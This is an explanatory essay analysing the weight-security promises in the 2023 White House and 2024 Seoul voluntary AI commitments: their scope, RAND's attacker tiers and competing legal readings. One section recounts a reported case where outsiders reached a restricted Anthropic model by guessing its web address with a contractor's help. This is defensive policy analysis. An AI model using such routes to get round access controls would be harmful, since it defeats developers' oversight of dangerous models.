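# Security promises in the 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul voluntary AI commitments

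## The two sets of promises and who made them

In July 2023 seven American AI companies agreed with the White House on eight voluntary commitments about how they would develop and release their most powerful models. In May 2024 sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. More companies joined both lists later. Most of the promises concern testing, public reporting and the labelling of AI-generated content. Both lists also include, in the same words, a promise to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft by outside attackers and insiders.

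### Model weights and insider threats

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of billions of numbers, called model weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips until the model predicts text well and follows instructions. The code that uses the weights to answer a question is short by comparison, and much of it is standard. The Biden administration called the weights "the most essential part of an AI system" in its fact sheet for the July 2023 announcement. The fact sheet is preserved in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

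A model's weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model without paying for the training and without the developer knowing. Customers of an online service send text to the company's servers and get text back, so the company can refuse a request, log it or close the account. The company can't do any of this to a thief who runs a copy, and it has no way to recall the copy. The thief can also train the model a little further to weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. However, the thief doesn't get the training data or the people who know how to build the next model, and running a very large model takes a lot of hardware.

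Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Meta does so with its Llama models, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, repeated in the Seoul announcement that it would open-source its language models. Published weights don't need protection from theft, so both texts cover only "unreleased" weights. People could dispute whether that word includes the weights of models that companies sell only as an online service.

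An insider threat is harm from someone who has authorised access. Besides spies, the term covers an engineer who copies the weights for a future employer, an administrator who is being blackmailed by a foreign intelligence service, and a researcher who carelessly leaves a password in a public code repository. A firewall does little against any of them because they already have access. The company can give fewer people access and monitor how they use it.

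### The White House commitments

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris convened the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House then hosted a second meeting, on cybersecurity threats and best practices. According to the fact sheet in AGORA, the companies had requested it. On 21 July Biden brought together seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to announce the first set of commitments. By then the administration had consulted twenty other governments about the commitments, including those of the United Kingdom and South Korea, which would run the next round.

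The full text is in a separate White House document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. It refers only to "several companies", and the fact sheet gives their names. A Press Herald opinion piece, *Take no comfort in Big Tech's commitment to responsible AI* (2023), pointed out that the document also has no letterhead, signature or date. Companies that agreed to the commitments are still usually called "signatories".

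The eight commitments stand under the headings safety, security and trust. Under safety the companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. The four promises under trust deal with marking AI-generated sound and images, public reporting, research on societal risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. Security has two. The fourth commitment is to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The third is the one about weights, and its heading runs:

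> Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights

In the White House text's explanatory paragraph, the companies promise to treat the weights as core intellectual property and limit access to people whose job requires it. They also promise to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning organised monitoring and investigation to catch misuse of authorised access, and to store and work with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". The stated purpose is to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", which covers both theft and leaks. The drafters did not specify how secure an environment must be to count as appropriate, or which attackers it must withstand.

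Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) summarises the weights promise in the same words as in July, although the administration changed the definition of which models counted. Cohere and Stability AI train their own models, whereas Nvidia mainly designs chips and Scale AI mainly prepares training data for others. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises the administration for giving all the companies the same text, noting that some promised to secure model weights although they largely do not develop models.

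Apple was the sixteenth and last company to join the White House commitments, on 26 July 2024. The administration announced this in one sentence of the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), a fact sheet otherwise about what federal agencies had done under Biden's executive order on AI.

### The Seoul commitments

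The second set of promises came from the second in a series of international summits, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Britain had hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the opening day of the 2024 summit, the two governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the names. In the commitments, "frontier AI" means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

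Nine of the sixteen Seoul signatories had already made the White House commitments. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the home countries of the other seven, a more international group. Only xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is American. Mistral AI is French, Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu.ai is Chinese, and it promised to guard its weights in the same words as its American competitors.

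The list grew again in February 2025, when four more companies brought the total to twenty. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK government's official web page for the text, records "additional organisations" in an update dated 7 February, the Friday before the follow-up summit in Paris. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them the same day as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

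| Companies | Joined the White House commitments | Joined the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 21 July 2023 | 21 May 2024 |
| Cohere, IBM | 12 September 2023 | 21 May 2024 |
| Nvidia | 12 September 2023 | 7 February 2025 |
| Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 12 September 2023 | no |
| Apple | 26 July 2024 | no |
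| G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai | no | 21 May 2024 |
| Magic, MiniMax, 01.ai | no | 7 February 2025 |

Twenty-six companies have therefore made the weights promise in one form or the other, and ten have made it twice.

The Seoul version has two parts. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which opens with the main new undertaking, in which each company promises to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. The framework is a document on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its frontier models. Ahead of the numbered paragraphs, the companies also "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices" and list them. The third item repeats the White House heading on weights word for word. The whole list follows the eight White House headings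 in their original order, with small edits (the last has "the world's greatest challenges" instead of "society's"). The British government openly named the US commitments among those the new ones built on.

The Seoul commitments omit the explanation under the White House heading. They do not restrict access to the weights to people who need them for their work, and they do not include an insider threat detection programme or a secure environment. Companies that agreed only in Seoul, such as xAI and Zhipu.ai, have therefore made much less detailed written promises than Google or OpenAI.

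Weights come up again in paragraph III, which has no counterpart in the White House text. The companies promise there to set out how they will keep risks within thresholds they have defined in advance, and the paragraph lists "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example of a measure they might use. This wording drops the word "proprietary" and the mention of insiders. In 2023 the companies promised to protect weights as valuable property, whereas paragraph III treats securing them as one way to keep a dangerous model's risk tolerable.

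### Legal standing

Neither list is law. Both texts use the word "voluntary", and neither contains a penalty or sets up a body to check on the companies. In the July 2023 document, the Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they meant to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that nobody had settled who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Two years later, Wang and colleagues still counted the lack of any monitoring mechanism as a key design flaw. The Seoul companies promised some public transparency about how they carry out the numbered paragraphs, but this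 means they report on themselves.

American lawyers disagreed about whether anyone could enforce the White House list indirectly. Orzechowski, Wray and Shao (2023), writing for the law firm Allen & Overy in *Biden administration secures commitment*, said that probably nobody could enforce it directly, since it is neither a statute nor a regulation. Proskauer's lawyers also found no enforcement mechanism, but in *Busy Week in AI* (2023) they raised the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could investigate a company that falsely claimed to comply. Kelley Drye's lawyers went further in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, arguing that the FTC can act on promises companies make to consumers, including those in blog posts. This view has a little third-hand support from inside the agency. In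 *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, a critical piece for the Hudson Institute, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner cite a Washington Post report in which an unnamed FTC official suggested that departures from the commitments might count as deceptive.

The narrower reading looks safer for model weights. The FTC would have to show that a company misled people, and "an appropriately secure environment" is a vague standard to judge a company against. A specific false statement about security would be easier to challenge. The agency also seems unlikely to pursue Naver or Zhipu.ai over the Seoul text.

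The change of government in Washington also raised doubt about whether the commitments still stood. On 30 October 2023 Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which his administration described as building on the voluntary commitments. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revoking order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), lists 78 executive orders and presidential memoranda. The company commitments are not among them, since a president cannot revoke a promise made by a company such as Google. Another White House order that month told officials to review everything the government had done "pursuant to" Biden's order. That review hardly covers the commitments either, because fifteen of the sixteen companies had joined before Biden signed his order. Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the commitments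 "were not undone".

A company can drop a voluntary promise without telling anyone, and for a few days in 2025 Anthropic appeared to have done so. In November 2024 it listed both the White House and the Seoul commitments on its transparency pages (Anthropic, 2024). OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the company had deleted the 2023 White House commitments from the site by early March 2025, apparently without notice, and credits the watchdog group The Midas Project with the discovery. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour them. The 2023 text has no procedure for leaving, so outsiders must rely largely on a company's own word to know whether it still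 considers itself bound.

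## Which model weights the promises covered

Both sets of commitments protect a model's weights only if the model is powerful enough and the weights are "unreleased". The two White House texts, from July and September 2023, and the Seoul text each set a different power condition. All three use the word "unreleased" without defining it.

### How powerful a model had to be

The July 2023 White House document applies the commitments only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The promise therefore did not cover the weights of GPT-4 itself on the day of the announcement.

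Tim Fist pointed this out within days in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a line-by-line commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He noted that the commitments left out any system no more capable than GPT-4 and also seemed to leave out systems built for a narrow purpose. Narrow systems can still be dangerous. Fist's colleague Caleb Withers mentioned researchers who had made a generative tool for discovering medicines look for poisons instead, which turned up thousands of potential chemical weapons. Such a tool is hardly more powerful "overall" than GPT-4, so its weights probably fall outside the July clause.

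The administration set a different threshold for the eight companies that joined in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers generative models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". The document gives no reason for the change, but an obvious one is that many of the newcomers were unlikely to train any model the July clause would have covered. Fist had written that the seven July companies included most of those able to build frontier systems.

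The Seoul definition of frontier AI, in AGORA's copy of the text, covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model that only equals them is covered. The definition excludes image generators, however good they are, because they aren't general-purpose.

A hypothetical company, Alder, shows how much the three clauses differ. Suppose a single score could rank all models, GPT-4 is the best in the world with a score of 100, and Alder's best model scores 60. Alder now trains a new model.

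| Alder's new model | July 2023 clause | September 2023 clause | Seoul definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small, cheap model scoring 50 | outside | outside | outside |
| A model scoring 80 | outside | inside | outside |
| A model scoring 100 | outside | inside | inside |
| A model scoring 110 | inside | inside | inside |
| An image generator better than DALL-E 2 and Alder's last one | inside | inside | outside |

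The September clause would require Alder to guard the model scoring 80, although anyone could already use a better one and a thief would gain little that is dangerous. The clause can also miss a model worth guarding. If Alder keeps its model scoring 110 in-house and then trains a smaller version scoring 105, the smaller version would beat everything on the market, but the clause would not cover it because it doesn't beat Alder's own best model.

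The 2023 White House commitments do not define "overall more powerful", and no single score measures it. A model can be better than GPT-4 at programming and worse at chemistry. In practice, each company decides whether its own models are covered.

The word "current" can be read in two ways. If it refers to the time when a company signed, GPT-4 remains the benchmark permanently, and the promises cover nearly every leading model since 2023. If the benchmark moves with the industry, a model drops out as soon as someone releases a better one. It arguably drops out on the day of its own release, since no model is more powerful than itself. The moving benchmark fits the September clause even less well, because a company's best model becomes "the most advanced model produced by the company" as soon as training ends, so the promise would lapse before the model was released.

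The drafters probably did not intend a model to leave the scope of the 2023 commitments on its release. In both 2023 documents, the commitment on marking AI-generated images and sound refers to "publicly available systems within scope", so a released model could evidently stay in scope. That fits a benchmark fixed at signing better than a moving one. The Seoul definition has no date either, but a moving benchmark is more plausible there, because "the most advanced models" in 2026 are not those of 2024. Under a moving benchmark, a model that has fallen behind would lose the protection of the Seoul promise, although a thief could do as much with its weights as before.

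It is also unclear whether the September clause ever applied to the seven companies that signed in July. Wang and colleagues say the change modified the commitments' scope, but the September document does not mention the earlier signatories.

### "Proprietary" and "unreleased"

The heading of the third White House commitment refers to "proprietary and unreleased model weights", but the paragraph under it mentions only "unreleased AI model weights for models in scope". Proprietary weights, in the ordinary sense, are weights a company owns and keeps for its own use.

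The heading could mean weights that are both proprietary and unreleased, or it could mean two groups, proprietary weights and unreleased weights. The difference matters for a model like GPT-4, which anyone can use but whose weights OpenAI keeps secret. Those weights are clearly proprietary, so if the heading means two groups, it covers them whatever "unreleased" means.

The paragraph under the heading doesn't mention proprietary weights again, which is evidence against reading "proprietary" and "unreleased" weights as two groups. The company promises to treat unreleased weights "as core intellectual property", but this describes how it will handle them and doesn't further limit which weights qualify. The word "proprietary" therefore seems to add little to the White House promise.

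The companies that joined only in Seoul, such as Naver and xAI, never agreed to that paragraph, so the idea of two groups is easier to defend for them. Paragraph III of the Seoul text leaves out the word "proprietary", but only in an example of a security measure, so the omission is weak evidence of what a promise elsewhere in the text covers.

### Models sold as an online service

Companies offer most leading models to the public as an online service and keep the weights on their own servers. If such weights count as "unreleased", the promise covers the most valuable models for years, but otherwise it covers them only until launch day.

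On a narrow reading, a model counts as released once the public can use it, and the promise to guard its weights then ends. The best evidence for this reading is the July scope clause, which calls GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 "currently released models", although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not published their weights. The July drafters evidently thought a company could release a model by offering it as a service. Other commitments use the word in the same way, such as the companies' promise to test "all major public releases of new models".

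On a broad reading, weights are unreleased until the company publishes them. The grammar favours this reading, since "unreleased" describes the weights in the third commitment and "released" describes the models in the scope clause. GPT-4, for example, was a released model with unreleased weights. The July fact sheet in AGORA also supports the broad reading, because it records the companies' agreement that the weights should "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". Fist took that line as the announcement's only reference to open-source AI. The third commitment also refers to "unsanctioned release", which makes sense only if release means the weights getting out.

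The September document further weakens the narrow reading. Its scope clause drops the list of released models, which was the strongest evidence for that reading, and compares a new model with what the company has "produced". The Seoul definition has no such list either, and it covers models that only match the most advanced ones, including many already on sale.

The purpose of the promise also supports the broad reading, under which weights stay covered after a model launches. A developer has no more control over a copy stolen after launch than over one stolen before. It would be strange for companies to guard the weights as core intellectual property during testing but have no duty to protect them once customers were paying to use the model. The broad reading is the better one for all three texts, although the July drafters could have made it explicit by writing "unpublished".

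Wang and colleagues in effect adopted it when they scored the companies. They judged each company by its flagship model at the end of 2024, which for OpenAI was o1 and for Anthropic a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both already on sale. They reasoned that the July clause named several flagship models and that the September clause referred to each company's most advanced one. This is a loose reading of the July clause, which named those models as the ones a covered model had to surpass. They also largely overlooked the word "unreleased". For Meta, they used Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta had published for anyone to download.

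Even under the broad reading, OpenAI's promise applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4. The promise therefore left out GPT-4's weights, although they were unreleased in July 2023.

### Hard cases

A model that a company uses only internally is clearly "unreleased", since nobody outside the company has the model or its weights. Both readings cover it if it is powerful enough. The Seoul companies also undertook to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, so their commitments plainly apply to some models that no customer has seen. In practice, though, outsiders may not know that an internal model exists, and then they can't ask how well the company guards it.

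Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are harder to classify. Tech Policy Press wrote in 2026 that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, after offering version 1.1 only through an API, which lets other software use a model on the developer's servers. The weights of version 1.2 are unreleased until Meta publishes them. They also belong to Meta until then, which supports calling them proprietary despite the plan to give them away, and the White House paragraph doesn't use that word anyway. A leak a month early would be an unsanctioned release, and it would take away Meta's chance to finish testing and perhaps change its mind.

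The promise stops protecting weights once the company publishes them. Paul Scharre, another CNAS commentator, called the fact sheet's line about releasing weights "only when intended" a "gaping hole" in the commitments. Meta had released Llama 2 that week, and an uncensored version of one of its variants appeared online within a day. His complaint is a fair criticism of the policy. The drafters wrote the promise to stop companies losing control of weights by accident or theft, so a company that releases them on purpose does not break it, provided someone has considered the security risks first.

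Developers often store model weights on another company's computers. They may train and run their models in data centres rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, for example. If a developer has signed, its promise seems to cover weights stored there. The White House paragraph makes no exception for rented data centres, and it doesn't specify whose employees may have access. The developer would have to arrange the secure environment and the limits on access through its contract with the host.

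A signatory that hosts other developers' models promises to treat weights as core intellectual property "for their business", which fits the weights it has trained but not a customer's. The September White House document states in its opening paragraph that companies have "different responsibilities depending on their roles", but does not list any for a host. If a developer that never signed keeps its weights with a host that did, probably no one has promised to protect them.

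Some signatories train no frontier models. A company that has never produced a model has no "most advanced model" to measure the next one against, so the September clause covers either any generative model it trains or none. Until it trains one, the promise covers nothing. For this reason, Wang and colleagues gave Palantir, by default, the marks for weight security, though they allowed that the commitment might become useful for such companies later. The clause works better for a company such as Adobe, which trains its own image generators. It covers the next generator that outperforms the last, even if a theft would threaten Adobe's business much more than anyone's safety.

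Neither text covers training methods or code. A rival that stole these could build a comparable model without the weights if it had the data and enough chips. Wang and colleagues did not count a company's restrictions on access to data and code as restrictions on access to weights. The White House drafters used trade secrets only as a standard of comparison. A company's programme for detecting insider threats to its weights should be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The drafters apparently assumed that companies already guarded their other secrets well.

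### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, Anthropic gave access to a handful of critical-infrastructure providers so they could repair their systems first. A few other people soon had access too.

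The story comes from Bloomberg News, and the other outlets largely relay its account. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of users in a private online forum gained access to Mythos the day it was announced and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. The Next Web adds that the group collects information about unreleased AI models and apparently guessed Mythos's web address from the way Anthropic had named its other models. The group was also helped by a member who worked for a third-party contractor, Fortune (2026) reported. The members supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

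Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had found no evidence so far of any effect on its own systems.

Anthropic's promises almost certainly covered Mythos, whose weights were unreleased on either reading, since even the chosen partners had only a limited preview. But none of these accounts reports that anyone copied the weights. The group used the model where Anthropic or its vendor was running it, so Anthropic could still revoke the group's access. CNAS (2024) lists this ability among the safeguards for models served through a web interface or an API.

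On the reported facts, Anthropic did not break the third White House commitment. The incident comes closer to breaching the duty described in the July document's introduction, "safeguarding their models against cyber and insider threats". That duty covers models and not just weights, and a contractor who helps friends get access to a restricted model is a fair example of an insider threat. However, the introduction sets out principles, and the specific promise that follows covers only weights. If a model is dangerous because of what its users can do with it, a few weeks of unnoticed use could do serious harm even if nobody stole the weights.

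## Which attackers the White House wording implied

The third White House commitment mentions cyberattacks and insider threats, which are ways of stealing weights, but does not specify which attackers a company must be able to stop. This omission matters because a company that easily keeps out a teenager with a downloaded hacking tool may barely slow down a large country's intelligence service, and stopping the intelligence service costs far more.

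The paragraph under the commitment's heading comes closest to indicating which attackers companies should defend against. Its references to intellectual property and trade secrets tie the standard to how each company already protects its own, and it gives no standard for judging whether an environment is "appropriately secure."

### A standard relative to the company

Under the White House text, companies treat weights as core intellectual property "for their business", which ranks the weights among the things a company values most but doesn't specify how well the company must guard them. A company that keeps its source code on a badly protected server could keep its weights there too and still be treating them as core intellectual property.

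The insider threat detection programme has to be consistent with what the companies provide for "their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", so the standard depends on each company's own practice. The drafters could have set the same target for every company by citing a published security standard.

The comparison with trade secrets also has a narrow scope. It comes directly after the detection programme, so it most naturally describes that programme, and perhaps the limits on access mentioned just before it. A separate sentence, beginning "In addition", covers the storage of the weights and doesn't mention trade secrets.

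That sentence calls for an appropriately secure environment "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release". A company could judge what is appropriate by how much the model is worth, who is likely to steal it or how much harm a thief could do, and these standards can lead to very different levels of security. The stated purpose hardly narrows the choice, because almost any security measure reduces the risk of theft. The heading is weaker still, because a company can "invest in" safeguards that turn out to be poor.

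Birch and Cedar are two hypothetical signatories. Birch is a large company that has had product designs stolen. It keeps its most valuable secrets on a separate network, requires two people to approve every copy, and has a team of twenty that investigates odd behaviour by staff. Cedar is a start-up that keeps its most valuable secrets in an ordinary online code repository. The forty engineers who need them log in with a password and a code from their phones, and one employee checks the access records on Friday afternoons. Each company now trains a model that the commitments cover, and guards the model's weights exactly as it guards those secrets.

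Both can claim to comply. The text requires every company to limit access and run a "robust" detection programme, but the only standard it gives for the programme is how the company treats its own secrets. Cedar meets that standard, though one could argue that a single employee on Friday afternoons isn't robust. An engineer who has agreed to sell the weights to a foreign government would face a serious obstacle at Birch and hardly any at Cedar.

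The safer company can fare worse under this comparison. If Birch moved its weights to a cheaper system, with one approval per copy and five investigators, they would still be much safer than Cedar's. But Birch would arguably be breaking its promise, because it would be protecting its product designs better than its weights.

### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND, an American research organisation, has since devised a scale that helps to compare the security of companies like these. For its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff from AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The experts judged how feasible each method was for five tiers of attacker, which RAND calls OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity". The matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe what a company needs to withstand each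 tier.

| Attacker tier | Who is in it | Security level | One measure RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random | SL1 | Staff get only the access their work requires |
| OC2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or don't pick a particular target | SL2 | The weights stay on servers and off employees' own devices |
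| OC3 | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees and industrial spies | SL3 | An insider threat programme |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | SL4 | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they give top priority | SL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network |

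The tiers classify operations, so the same government can appear in more than one. RAND estimates that the top states can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 operations for a few targets. Whether an AI company faces OC4 or OC5 therefore depends largely on how badly a government wants the company's model weights.

RAND puts insiders in OC3 together with criminal syndicates, because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment. A company at SL2 has not planned for insiders at all, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A disgruntled employee who acts alone clearly belongs in OC3. A theft by an employee whom an intelligence service has bribed or blackmailed is harder to place, but it probably belongs in OC4 or above, since the tiers are based on the resources behind an operation.

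RAND chose fixed levels partly to avoid the problem that Birch and Cedar illustrate. General security frameworks increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements, so organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security takes. RAND considers this reasonable where an organisation is mainly responsible for its own finances, but not where a breach would affect society broadly.

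The scale can't show what the White House drafters had in mind, because RAND published it in 2024, the year after the White House commitments. RAND warns that its lists of measures are not a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

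### Which tier each phrase reaches

The security level implied by "core intellectual property" varies by company. At Cedar, which protects its secrets with little more than passwords and phone codes, it is SL1 or SL2. At Birch it is probably close to SL3, the lowest level at which RAND recommends that more than one person approve sensitive access.

The duty to limit access to people whose job requires it is modest by RAND's standards. RAND lists this practice, known as least privilege, at SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs.

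The insider threat detection programme corresponds to a higher security level, because RAND first includes one at SL3. A company that runs such a programme has to treat its own staff as possible thieves, so the White House text commits every signatory to planning for one OC3 attacker, the malicious insider. This isn't a promise of SL3, which involves dozens of other measures, such as elite outside teams that try to break in and decoy systems that expose intruders. The commitment mentions none of these.

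An "appropriately secure environment" could mean anything from SL1 to SL4, but it can't have meant SL5, which would require withstanding every state attack. According to the introduction to the commitments, the companies were making them "immediately", and a year later RAND still found SL5 impossible to achieve. Even SL4 would have been hard to achieve in July 2023. One of its important measures is confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it, and in mid-2024 RAND judged that technology not ready for production.

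Later RAND research reveals a further weakness in using trade secrets as the benchmark. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies the same five attacker tiers to the techniques and know-how that make AI models better. These may well be an AI company's most valuable trade secrets. They are also harder to guard than weights, because they are spread across documents, conversations and researchers' memories, while a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers. The paper suggests that a company might reasonably aim for protection at the fourth tier for its weights and only the second for its techniques. A company that reads "consistent with" as "the same as" could therefore protect its weights only at the second tier and still satisfy the White House comparison.

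### The commercial reading

On a commercial reading, the White House text does not require companies to defend their weights against states. The argument has three premises:

1. A company must protect its weights as well as it protects its trade secrets.
2. A company decides how well to protect its trade secrets by how much it expects to lose from theft.
3. That expected loss leaves out harm to the public.

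If all three are true, the company never has to pay for security that is justified only by the harm to the public it would prevent. Defence against intelligence services is expensive and will often fall into that category.

The premise about trade secrets holds for the detection programme but is weaker for storage, where the drafters wrote "appropriately" and made no comparison to trade secrets. The premise about expected loss is a simplification, since companies also buy security because customers or insurers insist on it, but it is roughly how a business would be expected to behave. Tim Fist of CNAS noted in 2023 that companies had an obvious financial incentive to protect weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. RAND observes that discussions about commercial companies often leave out high-priority operations by states.

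Leaving out harm to the public can greatly change how much security seems worthwhile. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. Suppose the theft of a similar model by a foreign intelligence service would cost the developer $100 million and do $2 billion of damage to others, for example through cyberattacks. Suppose also that the developer could cut the yearly chance of such a theft from 5% to 1% by spending $20 million a year. That spending would reduce the developer's own expected losses by only $4 million a year, but it would reduce expected damage to others by $80 million a year.

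The developer would save 4% of $100 million, or $4 million a year, so the extra security would leave it $16 million worse off. If we count everyone's losses, the same security would save 4% of $2.1 billion, or $84 million a year, and would be well worth buying. The figures are invented, except for the cost of GPT-4, but a developer will tend to spend too little whenever most of the harm falls on others.

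A spy agency that steals the weights may do the developer less financial damage than a rival company, which could use them to sell a competing service. An agency that uses them in secret takes no customers away.

If someone uses a developer's stolen model in an attack, the developer bears some of the public harm through lawsuits, new regulation or a damaged reputation. These losses narrow the gap but are unlikely to close it.

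However, the premises don't quite support the conclusion. They show only that a company must defend its weights against states to the extent that it already defends its trade secrets against them. If Birch built its separate network to keep out a foreign intelligence service, it must defend its weights to the same standard. Cedar has never planned for such an attacker, so it has no such obligation.

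### The national-security reading

A national-security reading also requires companies to consider what a hostile state could do with the weights. The introduction to the White House document gives this reading some support, describing a duty to safeguard models and share best practices in order to "prevent misuse, reduce risks to society, and protect national security". If companies guard their weights to protect national security, keeping out only business rivals is not enough.

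The introduction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sentence can be read as making national security the purpose only of sharing best practices. The drafters also wrote of "significant national security threats" in the first commitment, on red-teaming, but in the third they wrote about intellectual property and trade secrets, which suggests that they chose to leave national security out.

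The scope of the July commitments fits the national-security reading better. The promise covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, although GPT-4 was already on sale and its weights were worth stealing. A promise meant to protect the companies' property would have started with the products they were already selling. A government also has little reason to ask companies to protect their own property, since they should want to do that anyway.

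Defenders of the commercial reading can reply that some companies weren't yet doing so. Bill Drexel of CNAS thought newer AI developers in particular might not fully recognise the threat of Chinese theft. A promise to put weights first among the company's own security priorities would then have been useful even in purely commercial terms.

States also steal trade secrets, so a company that protects its trade secrets well may already be planning for state attackers. Drexel mentioned China's history of intellectual property theft and industrial espionage in his comment on the weights commitment. This is a good objection to the claim that the White House text excludes states. But it sets no minimum for a company like Cedar, and it doesn't put even Birch at the top of RAND's scale. RAND lists Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily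 in security.

The word "appropriately" is the strongest evidence for the national-security reading. People usually judge whether security is appropriate by what could go wrong. In their first commitment, the companies promised to test for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, so they should notice when a model becomes more dangerous. If the tests showed that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, the storage that suited its predecessor might no longer be appropriate. A company would then have to plan for more capable attackers as its models became more capable.

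Each company decides for itself what is appropriate, and the White House text gives outsiders no standard for checking that decision. A company could sincerely conclude that SL2 was enough.

The commercial reading is more convincing for the detection programme, which the drafters tied to trade secrets, and the national-security reading for storage. Every signatory therefore has to plan for malicious insiders. A signatory also has to plan for attacks by states if it already does so for its trade secrets, or if its model is so dangerous that less secure storage would plainly be inappropriate. A company with weak security and a moderately dangerous model could probably ignore states without breaking its promise.

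### How lawyers, researchers and officials described the promise in 2023

Lawyers disagreed about how much importance to give possible attackers. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) said that adversaries, "whether rival companies or nation-states", might try to steal model weights. It gave this as the reason for the commitment and did not claim that companies had promised to withstand both. A company could agree that foreign governments want its weights and still deny that it had promised to stop them. The law firm also described the commitments as often broadly worded.

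*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, is closer to the commercial reading. It lists the treatment of weights as core intellectual property among the most notable undertakings and repeats the comparison with trade secrets, but it mentions no attacker. Its summary of the weights commitment also omits the reference to a secure environment, which contains the word that best supports a duty to defend against states.

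Like other lawyers at the time, they thought the FTC might act against a company that failed to keep its promises. The comparison with trade secrets would give the agency something definite to investigate, namely whether a company monitors access to its weights as closely as access to its best designs. In Cedar's case, the investigation would compare the security of its weights only with how Cedar protects its own designs.

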